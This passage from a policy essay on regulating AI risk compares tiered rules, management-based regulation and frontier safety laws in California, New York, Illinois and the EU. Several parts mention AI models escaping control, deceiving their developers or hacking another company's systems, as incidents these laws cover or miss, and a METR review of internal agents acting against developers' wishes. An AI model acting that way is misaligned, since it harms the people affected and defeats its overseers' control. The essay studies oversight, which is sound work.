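Black and Baldwin distinguish activities that could never do much harm from those that do little harm because someone manages them well. They also ask whether a risk is stable or likely to change or accumulate before the regulator looks again. A spam filter on a private email account is harmless almost no matter who runs it. A hiring tool whose vendor tests it every week may be fairly safe too, but only while the testing continues. If the regulator visits the vendor less often as a result and the vendor then dismisses its testers, the tool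 keeps its low risk score even though the testing that justified it has stopped.

The AI Act's categories avoid this problem because they ignore how well a company behaves, but they are vulnerable to customers finding new uses for a system. Suppose an employer sets up a general chatbot to rank job applicants. The chatbot was not high-risk when its developer sold it, but ranking applicants is on the high-risk list. The Act then treats the employer as the provider, with all of a provider's duties. The original developer normally has to help by supplying documentation and access for testing. If it clearly specified that customers must not turn its system into a high-risk one, however, it has no such duty, and the employer must assess a system whose workings only the developer knows.

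The Act has some ways of responding when risks change. A substantial change to a high-risk system requires a new conformity assessment, developers must monitor their systems after sale, and the Commission can add uses to the high-risk list. These measures work best for systems already in the top tier. For the others, regulators mostly have to wait for someone to notice a problem. The environmental officials whom Black and Baldwin surveyed relied partly on complaints to find problems, and said that those from the public could be inaccurate.

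### The case for calibration

The best argument for calibration is that regulators must choose what to inspect. In the London borough of Lambeth, Hampton found 3,487 premises for each trading standards officer. An officer who inspected two a day would need about eight years to visit them all once. If she doesn't choose by risk, she will choose by habit, convenience or who complained last, and some dangerous premises will wait eight years. AI regulators have the same problem with many more systems. The sponsors of Washington State's SB 5116 acknowledged this when they revised the bill to let the reviewing office decide which systems to examine first.

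Calibration also makes strict rules practical for high-risk products. The EU can require clinical evidence for heart valves because it does not require the same evidence for sticking plasters. A single standard for every device would have to be low enough for plasters to meet.

Some evidence suggests that regulators lose little by visiting low-risk sites less often. Black and Baldwin cite research in which longer gaps between inspections had very little or no effect on how quickly compliance declined. However, that research did not concern AI, and software usually changes faster than a farm or a factory.

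Uniform duties are hardest on small firms. Hampton cites a survey in which businesses with two employees spent over six hours a month per employee on government regulation and paperwork, compared with two hours at businesses with more than 50. Exempting a start-up that makes a spelling checker helps it a great deal, with almost no loss to the public.

That argument supports relief for low-risk products, not for small companies, but the 2026 amendments provide both. Small and medium-sized developers of high-risk systems may use simpler documentation and quality management systems, though their products must be just as safe. Company size is a poor guide to potential harm, since two people can build a hiring tool that screens a million applicants. It is better to help small developers with templates, advice and lower fees than to relax their testing requirements.

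### Whether tiers dilute rights

Fry objects that for some AI systems nobody can calculate the probability or effects of a bad outcome, so putting those systems in a risk tier gives a false impression of knowledge. She also argues that the idea of risk carries assumptions about whose interests matter and tends to leave out marginalised groups.

A score can hide who bears a harm. Suppose a hiring tool wrongly rejects 100 of 10,000 qualified applicants, an error rate of 1%. If 500 of the applicants are disabled and the tool wrongly rejects 50 of them, the error rate is 10% for disabled applicants and about 0.5% for everyone else. A tool that spread the same 100 errors evenly would get the same score. A regulator can correct this by measuring each group separately, but only if it has thought of the group and has the data. The amended Act helps a little by letting more developers and users process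 sensitive personal data, under strict conditions, to look for bias.

The objection from rights goes further. A right protects a person even when the harm is small, rare or confined to her, which are the features that put a system in a low tier. On this view, a woman treated unfairly by a low-tier system suffers the same wrong as she would from a high-tier one, and the law should not protect her less because the system rarely does it. European lawyers have already had this argument about the GDPR, and Kaminski cites Claudia Quelle's work on the possible conflict between protecting rights and regulating by risk.

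As defenders of the tiers can point out, a person harmed by a low-tier system keeps her legal rights. Data protection and equality law apply to systems in every tier, and the AI Act adds duties for some systems without removing any from the rest. Those rights are easier to enforce with evidence, though, and the Act requires detailed records only for high-tier systems. Public bodies that protect fundamental rights can request these records when they investigate, but there may be none if a low-tier system caused the harm.

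The critics are right that tiers can weaken rights in practice, but the damage comes from how little the bottom tier requires, not from the use of tiers. A legislature could require every system that makes decisions about people to tell them so and give them somewhere to complain, while reserving audits and outside assessors for the top tier. The complaints would also help the regulator spot many small harms with the same cause, provided the complaints line passed them on, which New York's helpline did not.

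## Building on companies' own risk management

A regulator who investigates a hiring tool depends heavily on records that the vendor kept for its own purposes. Some laws therefore start with the vendor's own risk management and try to improve it.

Legislatures can build on companies' own risk management in three ways, which people often confuse. If the more careful vendors test their tools every month for differences between men and women, a legislature could require every vendor to do the same. It could instead let vendors set their own schedules and punish any that promise monthly tests and then skip them. Or it could demand something that no vendor does willingly, such as letting an outsider repeat the tests. The first two approaches don't make the most careful vendors more careful. Requiring the common practice mostly affects firms that lag behind the rest of the industry. Enforcing promises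 affects firms that break their word, though it also gives cautious companies a reason to promise less.

### The cycle inside a company

NIST's AI Risk Management Framework, the voluntary guide from 2023, describes what a well-run company does under four headings: govern, map, measure and manage.

Governing means assigning responsibility and setting limits. A hiring-software vendor would decide who can stop a release and how much error the company will accept. Mapping means writing down who will use the tool, for which jobs, and who could suffer if it goes wrong. NIST expects the company to decide at this stage, at least initially, whether to build the tool. The vendor then measures the risks, for example by comparing selection rates for men and women, and records whatever it can't measure. To manage the risks, it ranks them and chooses whether to reduce, avoid, insure against or accept each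 one. If applicants complain after release, the vendor returns to mapping.

A frontier developer can follow the same cycle. It might measure how much a model helps someone plan a cyberattack, and manage the risk by adding safeguards or limiting who can use the model.

NIST deliberately lets companies decide how much risk is acceptable. A vendor could follow every step of the framework, find that its tool wrongly rejects 10% of qualified disabled applicants, accept that error rate, and still be using the framework as intended.

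### Planning as a legal duty

Management-based regulation makes a cycle of this kind compulsory but leaves the choice of safety measures to the company. Cary Coglianese and David Lazer set out the main justification in *Management-Based Regulation* (2003). A regulator can intervene when a firm plans, when it acts, or when its output appears. Rules about action specify the equipment or method, which works if the firms are alike and the regulator knows a good method. Rules about output limit things such as the amount of a pollutant in waste water, which works if the regulator can measure them. Food safety often fits neither approach, because factories differ too much for one method and inspectors can't test every carton for bacteria. The regulator can still make each factory study its own hazards, write a plan to control them and keep records of whether it followed the plan.

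In *Leashes, not guardrails* (2025), Coglianese and Crum made the same case for AI. They use "guardrails" to mean fixed rules about how developers must design a system or how well it must perform. They think AI is too varied, and changes too fast, for regulators to rely mainly on such rules. For instance, a law might forbid developers to use an applicant's race as a variable. The tool could still discriminate through postcodes, which correlate with race, and developers who aren't allowed to look at race could find it harder to notice.

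In Coglianese and Crum's analogy, a leash lets the dog explore while someone holds the other end. The law would require a developer to document what its system is for, identify how it might fail, try to make it misbehave, and monitor it after release. Regulators or outside auditors could inspect the plans. Coglianese and Crum suggest that an outside review of Uber's plans might have led to more night-time testing before the fatal 2018 crash.

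They would vary the duties with the danger. One of their tests is to ask what the worst thing the AI could cause is. A film recommender might at worst lead customers to cancel their subscriptions, while a pizza-delivery robot could cause a road accident. A system with a bad record might need more frequent monitoring, or even a regulator's approval of the company's management plan. A leash that strict resembles the company licence that Senators Blumenthal and Hawley proposed in 2023.

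The trouble with the leash analogy is that the company holds the leash, and it may be making a great deal of money from the AI it is supposed to restrain. Coglianese and Crum acknowledge that firms can "go through the motions", producing plans that nobody uses, and conclude that someone will have to audit them. But an auditor can confirm that a company wrote and followed a plan much more easily than she can judge whether the plan was any good. Judging it requires technical knowledge, and regulators left the planning to companies because they lacked that knowledge themselves.

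They also accept some fixed rules, such as a legal requirement that a chatbot give a crisis line number when a user asks how to harm himself. Their argument is therefore stronger against a law made up only of fixed rules than against the EU AI Act, which combines bans with continuous risk management.

### Evidence from factories and food

Several American states passed laws in the late 1980s and the 1990s that made factories plan how to use or release fewer toxic chemicals. Most of these laws did not require factories to carry out their plans. The economist Lori Bennear (2007) compared about 31,000 plants across the country and found that those in the 14 states with planning laws cut their reported releases by around 30% more than the others. The difference lasted for about six years after a state adopted its law and then faded.

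This is good evidence that a duty to plan can change what companies do, even when nobody tells them what to put in the plan. The effect could have faded for at least two reasons. Factories may have made the cheap improvements first and run out of them, in which case the laws had done most of what they could. Or managers may have stopped taking the exercise seriously and begun copying last year's plan. The first problem would be smaller for an AI law, because new models keep bringing new risks to reduce, but the second would probably be just as large.

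The figures also come from the factories' own reports to the government. A plant that had just studied its chemicals might count them differently, which could account for some of the change.

A second case is the American rule that requires juice makers to identify the hazards in their process, find the steps where they can control them, set limits for those steps and keep records. Coglianese and Crum cite a study by Travis Minor and Matt Parrett (2017) that found fewer foodborne illnesses after this rule took effect. But the rule also requires a treatment that kills 99.999% of the most dangerous microbe likely to be present. Some of the benefit may come from that numerical standard rather than from the planning, and nobody has a comparable standard for frontier models.

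Neither study concerns rare disasters, which are the main worry with frontier models. Oil refineries are a closer comparison. Since 1992 a federal rule has required them to analyse the risks of dangerous processes and manage them. In March 2005 an explosion at BP's refinery in Texas City killed 15 people. The US Chemical Safety Board found that managers had relied on a low rate of ordinary workplace injuries as evidence that the plant was safe, and that the federal safety agency had rarely carried out the thorough inspections meant to enforce the rule. The accident shows that a company can have a required risk programme and a low injury rate while running a seriously dangerous plant, though it doesn't show that the rule failed overall, since the rule may have prevented other accidents.

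Another advantage of the toxic-chemical laws was that planning often uncovered savings, because a factory that uses less solvent spends less on it. But an AI developer usually loses money when it delays a model to test whether the model could help with biological weapons.

### How company frameworks became law

A safety framework is a document in which an AI developer states which severe risks it tests for and what it will do at given levels of risk. Anthropic published the first in September 2023, and OpenAI and Google DeepMind followed within a year. At a summit in Seoul in May 2024, leading AI companies promised to publish such frameworks and to withhold any model that posed an unacceptable risk, though each company could decide what was unacceptable.

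California's legislature tried to go further that summer with Senator Scott Wiener's SB 1047. The bill would have required developers of the largest models to be able to shut them down completely, and placed duties on companies that supplied the computing power. Governor Gavin Newsom vetoed it in September 2024, objecting that a law covering only the largest models could give the public a false sense of security, since smaller ones might be just as dangerous.

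Newsom then commissioned an expert study. *The California Report on Frontier AI Policy* (Chayes, Cuéllar and colleagues, 2025) emphasised transparency, third-party testing and whistleblower protection. State legislators were already moving in that direction. The Carnegie Endowment (2025) observed that new bills focused more on transparency and less on liability, partly because of the fight over SB 1047.

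Newsom signed Wiener's next bill, SB 53, in September 2025. The law copies what the leading companies were doing. Its text, reproduced in AGORA's *California SB 53 September 2025* (2025), includes the legislature's finding that major developers had already made frameworks "an industry best practice" but that not all of them reported consistently. Newsom had objected that SB 1047 left out smaller models, but SB 53 leaves them out too. Its main duties fall on developers that pass a computation threshold and have more than $500 million in annual revenue.

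Such a developer must write, publish and comply with a framework for catastrophic risks. The law defines these as foreseeable risks that a model will contribute to killing or seriously injuring more than 50 people, or to more than $1 billion in property damage, in a single incident. The harm must come from the model helping with weapons of mass destruction, carrying out a cyberattack or serious crime without meaningful human oversight, or escaping control. The framework must explain how the developer sets danger thresholds, chooses safeguards, protects its models from theft and manages the models it uses internally.

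With each new model, the developer publishes a report summarising its risk assessments and how far outsiders took part in them. The developer may redact trade secrets and security-sensitive details if it explains why. It also sends the state's Office of Emergency Services a summary of the risks from its internal use of models, usually every three months.

The words "comply with" in SB 53 make a voluntary document enforceable. The law also forbids materially false or misleading statements about catastrophic risk, unless the developer made them reasonably and in good faith. But it does not require any particular level of safety. A developer must describe how it reviews its safeguards before a release, but it may conclude from that review that a considerable risk is acceptable.

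*Trust but Verify* (Singer, Bateman and colleagues, 2026) defends this design as a way out of an "evidence dilemma". Legislators may entrench bad policies in law if they act too early, or leave people exposed to serious harm if they wait. On this view, SB 53 lets companies design their own precautions because they have most of the expertise, makes them disclose their evidence, and gives officials some means of checking it. This is a sensible way to learn, but it provides less protection if a catastrophe comes before the learning is finished.

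New York's legislature passed the Responsible AI Safety and Education (RAISE) Act in June 2025, and Governor Kathy Hochul signed it that December. According to CSIS, the final text dropped earlier provisions that would have banned developers from releasing high-risk models and required outside audits and whistleblower protection.

Illinois went further than both in July 2026, when Governor JB Pritzker signed SB 315. The law requires large developers to hire an independent auditor every year to check their compliance (Levi, Ridgway and colleagues, *Illinois Enacts AI Safety Law*, 2026). They must also give employees an anonymous way to report concerns, send monthly updates to anyone who does, and brief directors every quarter (Davis Wright Tremaine, *Illinois Enacts Frontier AI Safety Law*, 2026).

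### Why the milder bills passed

CSIS compared nine frameworks, including six state bills, the EU's Code of Practice and a proposal by Anthropic. It found that the strictest state proposals had failed, while more modest ones that mirrored industry practice had become law. All nine included a safety framework, some publication of it, risk assessment and risk mitigation. Bills also tended to lose their most contested provisions as they moved forward. SB 53, for example, gained an outside-audit requirement in July 2025 but lost it before the final vote. *California's AI Safety Law Beats New York's to Finish Line* (Winshell, 2025) attributes the weakening of SB 53 to lobbying by the technology industry.

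The pattern is real, but it rests on a handful of bills, and only one of the stricter ones got as far as a veto. It also concerns what politicians would accept, not what reduces risk. Illinois complicates the pattern further, since it suggests that what the industry will tolerate changes. The state's audit rule is stricter than anything in California or New York, yet *Pritzker signs bill mandating third-party safety audits of AI models* (Zimmermann, 2026) reports that Anthropic and OpenAI both endorsed the bill before it passed.

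CSIS thinks the similarities arose because the same experts, companies and campaign groups worked on several of these texts at once. Companies also have reason to want similar laws, because one compliance programme can then serve several states. According to MultiState's *State AI Safety Laws Expand as Illinois Adopts Third-Party Oversight*, OpenAI has endorsed the state laws as the basis for a de facto national standard, which it calls "reverse federalism".

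Support for the approach extends to people who usually distrust regulation. *Regulating the Frontier* (2026), a study by John Bailey for the conservative-leaning American Enterprise Institute, calls mandated transparency "the right starting point" for a technology that changes faster than detailed rules can follow. This is close to the argument for leashes. Even if transparency is the right starting point, it may leave the hardest cases to later laws, and the case for SB 53 depends a good deal on whether legislators use the evidence it produces.

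### The four regimes compared

The safety chapter of the EU's General-Purpose AI Code of Practice, published in July 2025, resembles the American laws but is more demanding. A developer that signs it sends the EU's AI Office a framework and a report on each of its most capable models. The developer also commits not to release a model until it has judged the risks acceptable by criteria it sets itself. Meta refused to sign, but the AI Act's duties apply whether or not a developer signs.

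The Code requires outside evaluation, with exceptions for models similar to one already judged safe and for developers that can't find suitable experts. Even this requirement provoked a long argument. Companies complained that it went beyond the Act, while Yoshua Bengio, the computer scientist who led the group drafting the technical measures, insisted that companies should not "grade their own homework".

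| | California SB 53 | New York RAISE Act | Illinois SB 315 | EU Code and AI Act |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| In force | January 2026 | January 2027 | January 2027, audits from January 2028 | August 2025, fines from August 2026 |
| Harms covered | Catastrophes | Catastrophes | Catastrophes | Also threats to rights and large-scale manipulation |
| Deadline for reporting an incident | 15 days | 72 hours | 72 hours or 15 days (summaries differ) | 2 to 15 days, depending on the harm |
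| If lives are in imminent danger | 24 hours | 24 hours | 24 hours | No separate deadline |
| Outside checks | Disclose whether used | Disclose whether used | Yearly compliance audit | Outside evaluation, with exceptions |
| Maximum penalty | $1 million per violation | $1 million, then $3 million | $1 million, then $3 million | 3% of worldwide turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher |

Latham & Watkins' *Illinois Joins Growing State Level Effort to Regulate Frontier AI* (2026) gives the penalties and dates in the Illinois law. CSIS, whose analysis ended in June, lists the law's reporting deadline as 15 days, but a guide from Carahsoft, a company that sells technology to governments, lists it as 72 hours. Carahsoft's figure is more likely to be current because it wrote the guide after Pritzker signed the law.

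A short reporting deadline is of little use if the law doesn't count the event as an incident. In California, the theft of a model or its escape from control counts as a "critical safety incident" only if someone dies or suffers bodily injury. Other harm must reach the scale of a catastrophe. A model's deception of its developer counts only if it happens outside a test and shows a materially higher risk of catastrophe. If a model broke into another company's computers and copied data without injuring anyone, the model's developer might not have to report it.

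Something like this has already happened. Pho (2026), in *California's first AI safety law didn't cover the first rogue AI hacks*, reported that SB 53 did not apply to a hack involving OpenAI, and that Wiener now regards the omission as a mistake. The wider European definition has not solved the problem either. According to the Institute for Law & AI's *The EU AI Act Mandates AI Incident Reporting*, OpenAI did not report a May 2026 incident involving RubyGems, a service that distributes software packages. The institute thinks uncertainty about the scope of the EU duty may be partly why.

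These gaps weaken the argument that SB 53 will generate evidence for later laws. Near misses are valuable evidence because they show how a catastrophe might begin, but reporting them is optional unless they meet the law's definition of a reportable incident. Incident reports are also exempt from California's public records law. The public will get anonymised annual summaries, due from January 2027.

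### What an auditor checks

Under the Illinois law, a compliance auditor checks whether the developer did what its framework and the statute required. This is useful because an outsider reading a published report can't tell whether the tests took place as described. But a developer could pass easily if its framework is vague, or might fail over a single missed test if its framework is demanding. Judging whether a model is safe to release is a separate task for an evaluator who tests the model itself.

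Illinois places duties on auditors as well as developers, and penalizes auditors who neglect theirs. CSIS worries that this could deter the small independent groups that do much of the outside testing. A developer also chooses and pays its auditor. Financial audits work the same way, and lawmakers had to add rules about auditors' independence after several auditors missed large frauds.

The federal government has adopted a voluntary version of the idea. On September 29, 2026, leading AI companies signed the White House Accord on Super Intelligence with President Trump. Reuters reported in *Trump's AI task force sets deadline for external auditor* (2026) that Anthropic, Google, Meta, Nvidia, OpenAI and SpaceX had agreed to form internal safety teams and hire outside auditors by December 31. Minimum standards for the companies' internal controls aren't due until January 31, 2027, so the companies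 will choose their auditors before anyone has settled what standards to audit them against. This matters less if the contracts can change, and hiring early gives auditors time to learn how each company works.

The Accord requires more than some of these companies were doing, but it is an agreement, not a law. If a company dismissed its auditor next year, the White House could criticise it or threaten to use other powers. The June directive against Anthropic showed that such threats can be effective but are unpredictable.

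### When safety costs the company more than it gains

The main objection to relying on companies' own risk management is that a company weighs the cost of a precaution against its own losses, even though other people may bear most of the harm.

Take a safety measure that costs $20 million and reduces the chance of a $1,000 million loss from 10% to 5%. The expected benefit to society is

(0.10 − 0.05) × 1,000 = $50 million

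which is well above the cost. Now say that the company would bear 30% of the loss, through damage to its own business and compensation it had to pay, while strangers bore the rest. Its own expected benefit is

0.30 × 50 = $15 million

so it would lose $5 million by adopting the measure. Its managers could follow NIST's cycle perfectly, estimate every number correctly and decline.

In general, if the company bears a share s of a loss L, and a measure costing c lowers the probability by d, the company will adopt it when

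s × d × L > c

while society gains whenever d × L > c. Here the company would need to bear at least 40% of the loss. The objection has little force against risks that fall mostly on the company. If thieves stole a developer's newest model, for example, the developer would lose much of its lead over its rivals, so it has good reason to guard the model without a law. It has more force against a pandemic that a model helped to start.

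Defenders of private risk management have three replies, and the example can test each of them.

One is reputation, because a company that loses customers after a disaster loses more than the compensation it pays. In the example, an extra $100 million of lost business would bring the company's loss to $400 million, and 5% of that is $20 million, just enough to make the measure worthwhile. Hospitals and banks might well leave a developer whose model had caused a serious accident. But they would need to know which model was responsible, and that would be hard to establish if an attacker had used several. A disaster may also damage the whole industry's reputation, in which case careful companies bear part of the loss from a careless one's mistake.

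Liability works more directly by raising the share that the company pays. If courts made it pay for 40% of the damage or more, it would have no reason to decline. The difficulty is that a company can't pay more than it has. If this one were worth $250 million in total, the most it could expect to gain from the measure would be

0.05 × 250 = $12.5 million

and no court could change that. The largest developers are worth far more, but the losses from a pandemic could exceed even their resources. Victims also face the problems of proof that make lawsuits over hiring tools so difficult. The state laws do little to help them, since legislators moved away from liability after SB 1047.

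The remaining reply is that a law can enforce the company's promises. Suppose the framework promised this measure. Skipping it would save the company $5 million on balance, so the expected penalty must exceed $5 million to deter it. SB 53 caps the penalty for one violation at $1 million, which would be too little even if the state were certain to find out, though a company that skipped the measure for several models might face several penalties. The EU's maximum fine is at least €15 million. At one dollar to the euro, a fine of that size would be enough if the company put its chance of paying it in full above one in three.

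Yet a penalty can enforce only the promises a company has made. A company that expects a measure to lose money can leave it out of its framework, and under SB 53 it may remove a promise later if it publishes the change and a justification within 30 days.

The original argument for management-based regulation, that the regulator doesn't know which measures to require, is also an objection to requiring this measure by law. A partial answer would be to make each developer tell the regulator which precautions it had considered and rejected, with its estimates of their cost and effect. The regulator could then order those whose benefit to society justified their cost, such as the $20 million measure here. Developers would be tempted to exaggerate the costs, so the regulator would need some independent expertise, but much less than it would need to design the precautions itself.

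### Whether developers keep their promises

CSIS collects the grades that several groups have given companies' safety practices. The Future of Life Institute, which campaigns for stronger AI regulation, found in its 2025 index that only three of seven firms reported substantive testing for dangerous capabilities linked to risks such as bioterrorism. The Midas Project, a watchdog group, gave Anthropic a B– and the other leading developers a C or worse in its tracker of the Seoul commitments. SaferAI's highest rating for a company's risk management was 34%.

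Three separate groups gave companies low grades, and those grades deserve some weight. But all three groups wanted companies to do more, chose their own criteria and relied largely on what the companies published, so a company that tested thoroughly but published little would score badly. The grades are better evidence of how much an outsider can verify than of how dangerous the models are.

Elon Musk's xAI published a draft framework in February 2025, promised a final version within three months and missed its own deadline. Google released Gemini 2.5 Pro to the public that March, describing the release as experimental, and published its safety report some weeks later. SB 53 would now require the report by the time of release, which is a real gain from copying good practice into law. However, the statute exempts models supplied primarily for evaluation, and a company might try to fit an "experimental"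 release into that exception.

Other companies have changed the promises themselves. In April 2025 OpenAI revised its framework to say that it might adjust its requirements if a rival released a high-risk model without comparable safeguards. In February 2026 Anthropic gave up its commitment not to train more capable models unless it could ensure in advance that its safeguards were adequate. It argued that stopping alone would do little good while competitors carried on. That may be true, and explaining such a change openly is better than quietly ignoring the framework. But the argument also reflects the cost-sharing problem. A precaution costs a company more when its rivals don't take it, so the promises are likely to weaken when competition is most intense.

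In an early dispute under SB 53, the Midas Project accused OpenAI in February 2026 of breaking the law by releasing GPT-5.3-Codex, a programming model that OpenAI had rated as highly capable in cybersecurity, without all the safeguards its framework required at that level. OpenAI replied that those safeguards were only for models that could also act independently over long periods, but accepted that the wording was ambiguous. When a company writes the rules it must obey, ambiguity can protect it, so the prospect of enforcement gives it a reason to avoid being too precise. California's attorney general does not appear to have announced a penalty against any developer under SB 53 so far.

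Developers sometimes restrain themselves at a commercial cost. In April 2026 Anthropic withheld its Mythos model from general release because of its ability to find security flaws, and gave it only to selected organisations. CSIS considers this consistent with the Seoul commitments but notes that no authority could have compelled it, and that another company might have decided differently. The decision is good evidence that private risk management can work at a company that takes it seriously, but it provides little evidence about the rest of the industry.

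California may soon require more of AI developers than they have promised. On November 18, 2026, Newsom proposed baseline safety standards for developers, mandatory third-party oversight and a state power to shut down AI systems in an emergency (Rubio-Licht, 2026, *Newsom pitches California AI rules as US template*). Two years earlier, he vetoed a bill that would have required developers to build in a way to shut down their systems.

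## Whether the aims obstruct one another

California's SB 53 makes developers design their own precautions and then publish them. If having to publish makes developers search less thoroughly for dangers, the law damages the risk management it relies on. Kaminski warned that the models of risk regulation could work against each other in this way. She also doubted that public deliberation could keep pace with a company's continuing internal checks. A separate worry about licensing is that an agency that depends on a company for information may find it hard to refuse that company permission.

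### Publicity and candour

Kaminski describes a "risk management chilling effect", the argument that a company will manage its risks less well if it has to disclose to the public how it manages them, because it fears punishment or the theft of its secrets. She attributes this argument to people who favour enterprise risk management, and calls the conflict "purported". She is sceptical that companies would reduce risks on the public's behalf if no outsider could hold them to account.

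In *An Institutional View of Algorithmic Impact Assessments* (2021), the legal scholar Andrew Selbst explains how mandatory publication could undermine impact assessments. He gives the assessments two purposes: to make developers think about harm early, while the design is still easy to change, and to record what they decided and why, so that policymakers can learn from it. Both depend on staff writing honestly about things that outsiders cannot see. If companies must publish the assessments, Selbst expects them to lobby against the law and to write vaguer documents that reveal little to rivals and critics.

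Kaminski's version is mainly about how well companies manage risk, while Selbst's is mainly about what they write down. A vendor that stops testing its hiring tool on older applicants no longer knows how the tool treats them. If it instead runs the test but records only that "performance varied across groups", it still knows, and a regulator with the power to question its engineers could find out.

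Selbst would therefore accept something like the GDPR's arrangement, in which a company answers to a regulator but doesn't have to publish its assessment. The regulator could publish reports on what it learned. He admits that secrecy makes regulatory capture more likely, and that something else would have to provide the accountability that publication gives.

Selbst's own account of companies suggests that secrecy would not make them very candid either. He argues that organisations tend to translate legal duties into business terms, which he calls "legal managerialism". A duty not to discriminate, for example, becomes a programme for avoiding lawsuits. He draws on the sociologist Lauren Edelman, who found that employers responded to vague discrimination laws by creating offices and training courses. Judges then treated these as evidence of compliance, even where little had changed for workers.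 A vendor could produce an equally empty assessment even if only a regulator would see it.

Selbst proposes writing some concrete minimum outcomes into the law, because companies can weaken a duty most easily when its meaning is unclear. He concedes that firm standards may lead companies to treat the regulator as an opponent and do no more than the law requires. He is more hopeful about record-keeping than about early redesign, because policymakers can learn a good deal even if only some companies complete their assessments properly.

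The form of the questions also matters. Canada's government requires its agencies to answer about 60 questions on each automated decision system, most of them multiple choice, and posts the written answers online. Multiple-choice questions are hard to answer vaguely. But Selbst points out that a fixed list can only cover problems its writers already know about, while an open question might lead a developer to reveal a new one. A regulator can therefore learn the most from open questions, though they are also the easiest for developers to evade.

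### What happened in aviation and pollution control

On December 1, 1974, a TWA airliner approaching Washington hit a mountain in Virginia, killing all 92 people on board. Six weeks earlier, a United Airlines crew had misread the same approach instructions and narrowly avoided crashing. United warned its own pilots, but the warning did not reach TWA. The FAA set up a reporting scheme in 1975, but pilots had reason to be wary of reporting their mistakes to the agency that could suspend their licences. NASA, which could not suspend licences, took over collecting the reports the next year.

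NASA removes names and other identifying details from the reports. The FAA generally waives the penalty for an unintentional violation if the person reported it within ten days, though the waiver does not cover accidents or crimes. NASA has received well over a million reports, which is good evidence that fear of punishment keeps people quiet and that confidentiality helps get them to report.

The aviation reporting scheme is weaker evidence against publicity, because NASA publishes many of the reports in a searchable database without identifying who made the mistake. The scheme also works alongside strict licensing, since airlines and aircraft still need the FAA's permission to fly. AI law could copy the protection for individual employees fairly easily. Hiding the company's identity would be harder, because only a few firms build frontier models and a detailed report would often reveal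 which one was involved.

Environmental law offers a test of whether legal protection makes companies look harder for their own violations. Starting with Oregon in 1993, more than 20 US states let companies keep their environmental self-audits out of court, or waived penalties for violations that companies found, reported and fixed. If fear of exposure had been the main thing stopping companies from doing audits, these laws should have produced many more of them. A 1998 survey by the National Conference of State Legislatures found that factories in states with such laws were about as likely to audit themselves as factories elsewhere. The factories reported their own behaviour, so the survey is not conclusive.

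In a study of a similar federal scheme, Jodi Short and Michael Toffel (2008) found that facilities were more likely to report their own violations if they had immunity from prosecution, but also if they had recently faced inspection or other enforcement. Alexander Pfaff and Chris Sanchirico (2004) found that the violations companies reported under the scheme were typically minor compared with those the government found itself, and often concerned paperwork. Leniency persuaded companies to report some violations, but apparently not the most serious ones.

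Mandatory disclosure has a better record than the candour objection implies. After a gas leak at a pesticide plant killed thousands of people in Bhopal, India, in 1984, Congress required American factories to report their releases of listed toxic chemicals every year, and the government published each factory's figures. Between 1988 and 1999, reported releases of the chemicals that stayed on the list fell by nearly half. Shameek Konar and Mark Cohen (1997) found that the companies whose share prices fell most when the figures came out went on to cut their emissions more than others in their industries.

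But those reductions were partly due to how factories reported their releases. Scott de Marchi and James Hamilton (2006) were able to check the factories' figures because government monitors also measured the air, and they found that some of the large declines did not appear in the monitors' readings. The figures for lead and nitric acid also had an unnatural pattern of digits, which suggested that some factories had not measured their releases carefully. Publicity seems to have reduced pollution but also made some of the reports less reliable.

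An outsider can check a hiring tool in much the same way, by running it on test applications, but checking a frontier model's dangerous abilities usually requires access that only the developer can give.

### When a company finds less and fixes more

Suppose a vendor tests its hiring tool in private and finds 20 problems. It fixes only half because nobody outside knows about them. If it has to publish its findings, it searches less thoroughly and finds only 12, but fixes 90% of those out of embarrassment.

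| | Problems found | Share fixed | Problems fixed |
|---|---|---|---|
| Private testing | 20 | 50% | 10 |
| Published testing | 12 | 90% | 10.8 |

In this example, publication has a chilling effect, since the vendor finds eight fewer problems, but applicants are still slightly better off. If the vendor found 11 problems instead of 12, it would fix only 9.9, and applicants would be worse off than without publication. If it finds 12, it must fix more than 83% of them for publication to leave applicants better off.

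Counting problems also assumes that they are all equally harmful. Let one of the 20 do ten times as much harm as each of the others, and suppose that the vendor would fix it in private but would avoid looking for it if it had to publish. Private testing then prevents 10 + 9 = 19 units of harm, while publication still prevents 10.8. Now suppose that the vendor would find the serious problem either way, but in private would leave it alone because the repair is expensive. Private testing prevents 10 units, and publication prevents

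0.9 × (10 + 11) = 18.9

So a lot depends on whether companies are more inclined to avoid finding their worst problems or to avoid fixing them. A vendor gains little by not looking for bias that a journalist could quickly find. But if a frontier developer never tests whether its model can help make a biological weapon, nobody may know until somebody uses it to make one. The candour objection is therefore strongest for frontier models. One answer is to make the most important tests compulsory, because a developer can't easily avoid finding what it is required to look for.

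Publication can also be partial or delayed, though the example treats it as all or nothing. Under the Algorithmic Accountability Act, a bill introduced in Congress in 2022, the Federal Trade Commission would have published an annual report and a database containing parts of companies' assessments, while the companies kept the full versions private. Kaminski calls this a creative partial approach. In software security, a researcher who finds a flaw can tell the manufacturer privately and publish it after a fixed period, often 90 days. This gives the manufacturer time to repair the flaw and a strong reason to do so before the deadline.

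### Constant change and occasional deliberation

Washington State's SB 5116 would have required at least 30 days of public comment on each agency's report. A hiring vendor may retrain its software every month. If each new version needed its own 30-day comment period, comment periods would take up at least 360 days a year, and each version would be approved at about the time its replacement was ready.

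Kaminski thinks maintaining democratic accountability throughout a system's life would be impossible or at least "extremely costly". She thinks this is why bills like Washington's consult the public beforehand and leave later checks to officials. NIST's framework, the GDPR and the AI Act instead expect companies to repeat their assessments as risks change. Selbst finds a single comment period unsatisfactory because solving a problem together takes several exchanges.

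The conflict is much smaller if the public does not have to judge every version of an AI system. Retraining a hiring tool changes how many women it rejects without changing how many wrongful rejections people are willing to tolerate.

| Matter | Hiring tool | Frontier model | When to take it up |
|---|---|---|---|
| Forbidden uses | Judging personality from a face | Helping to make biological weapons | Every few years |
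| Acceptable risk | Lowest impact ratio allowed | How much help with cyberattacks to tolerate | Every few years, or after a surprise |
| Test results | This version's impact ratios | This version's hacking ability | Each significant change |
| Incidents | Complaints of wrongful rejection | Break-ins, escapes from control | As they happen |

Citizens could deliberate about which uses to forbid and how much risk to accept, and evaluators could then check each version of an AI system against the standard citizens set. The results would have to be public, or citizens could not tell if their standard was failing.

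Even the technical checks need not be tied to model releases. The *Frontier Risk Report (February to March 2026)* describes a pilot review by METR, a nonprofit that evaluates frontier models, of how AI agents inside Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI might act against their developers' wishes. Each company gave METR access to its most capable internal models, including the unedited reasoning the models write before answering. METR intended the review to recur at intervals and to cover a whole company. A review tied to releases can miss a model that staff have used internally for months.

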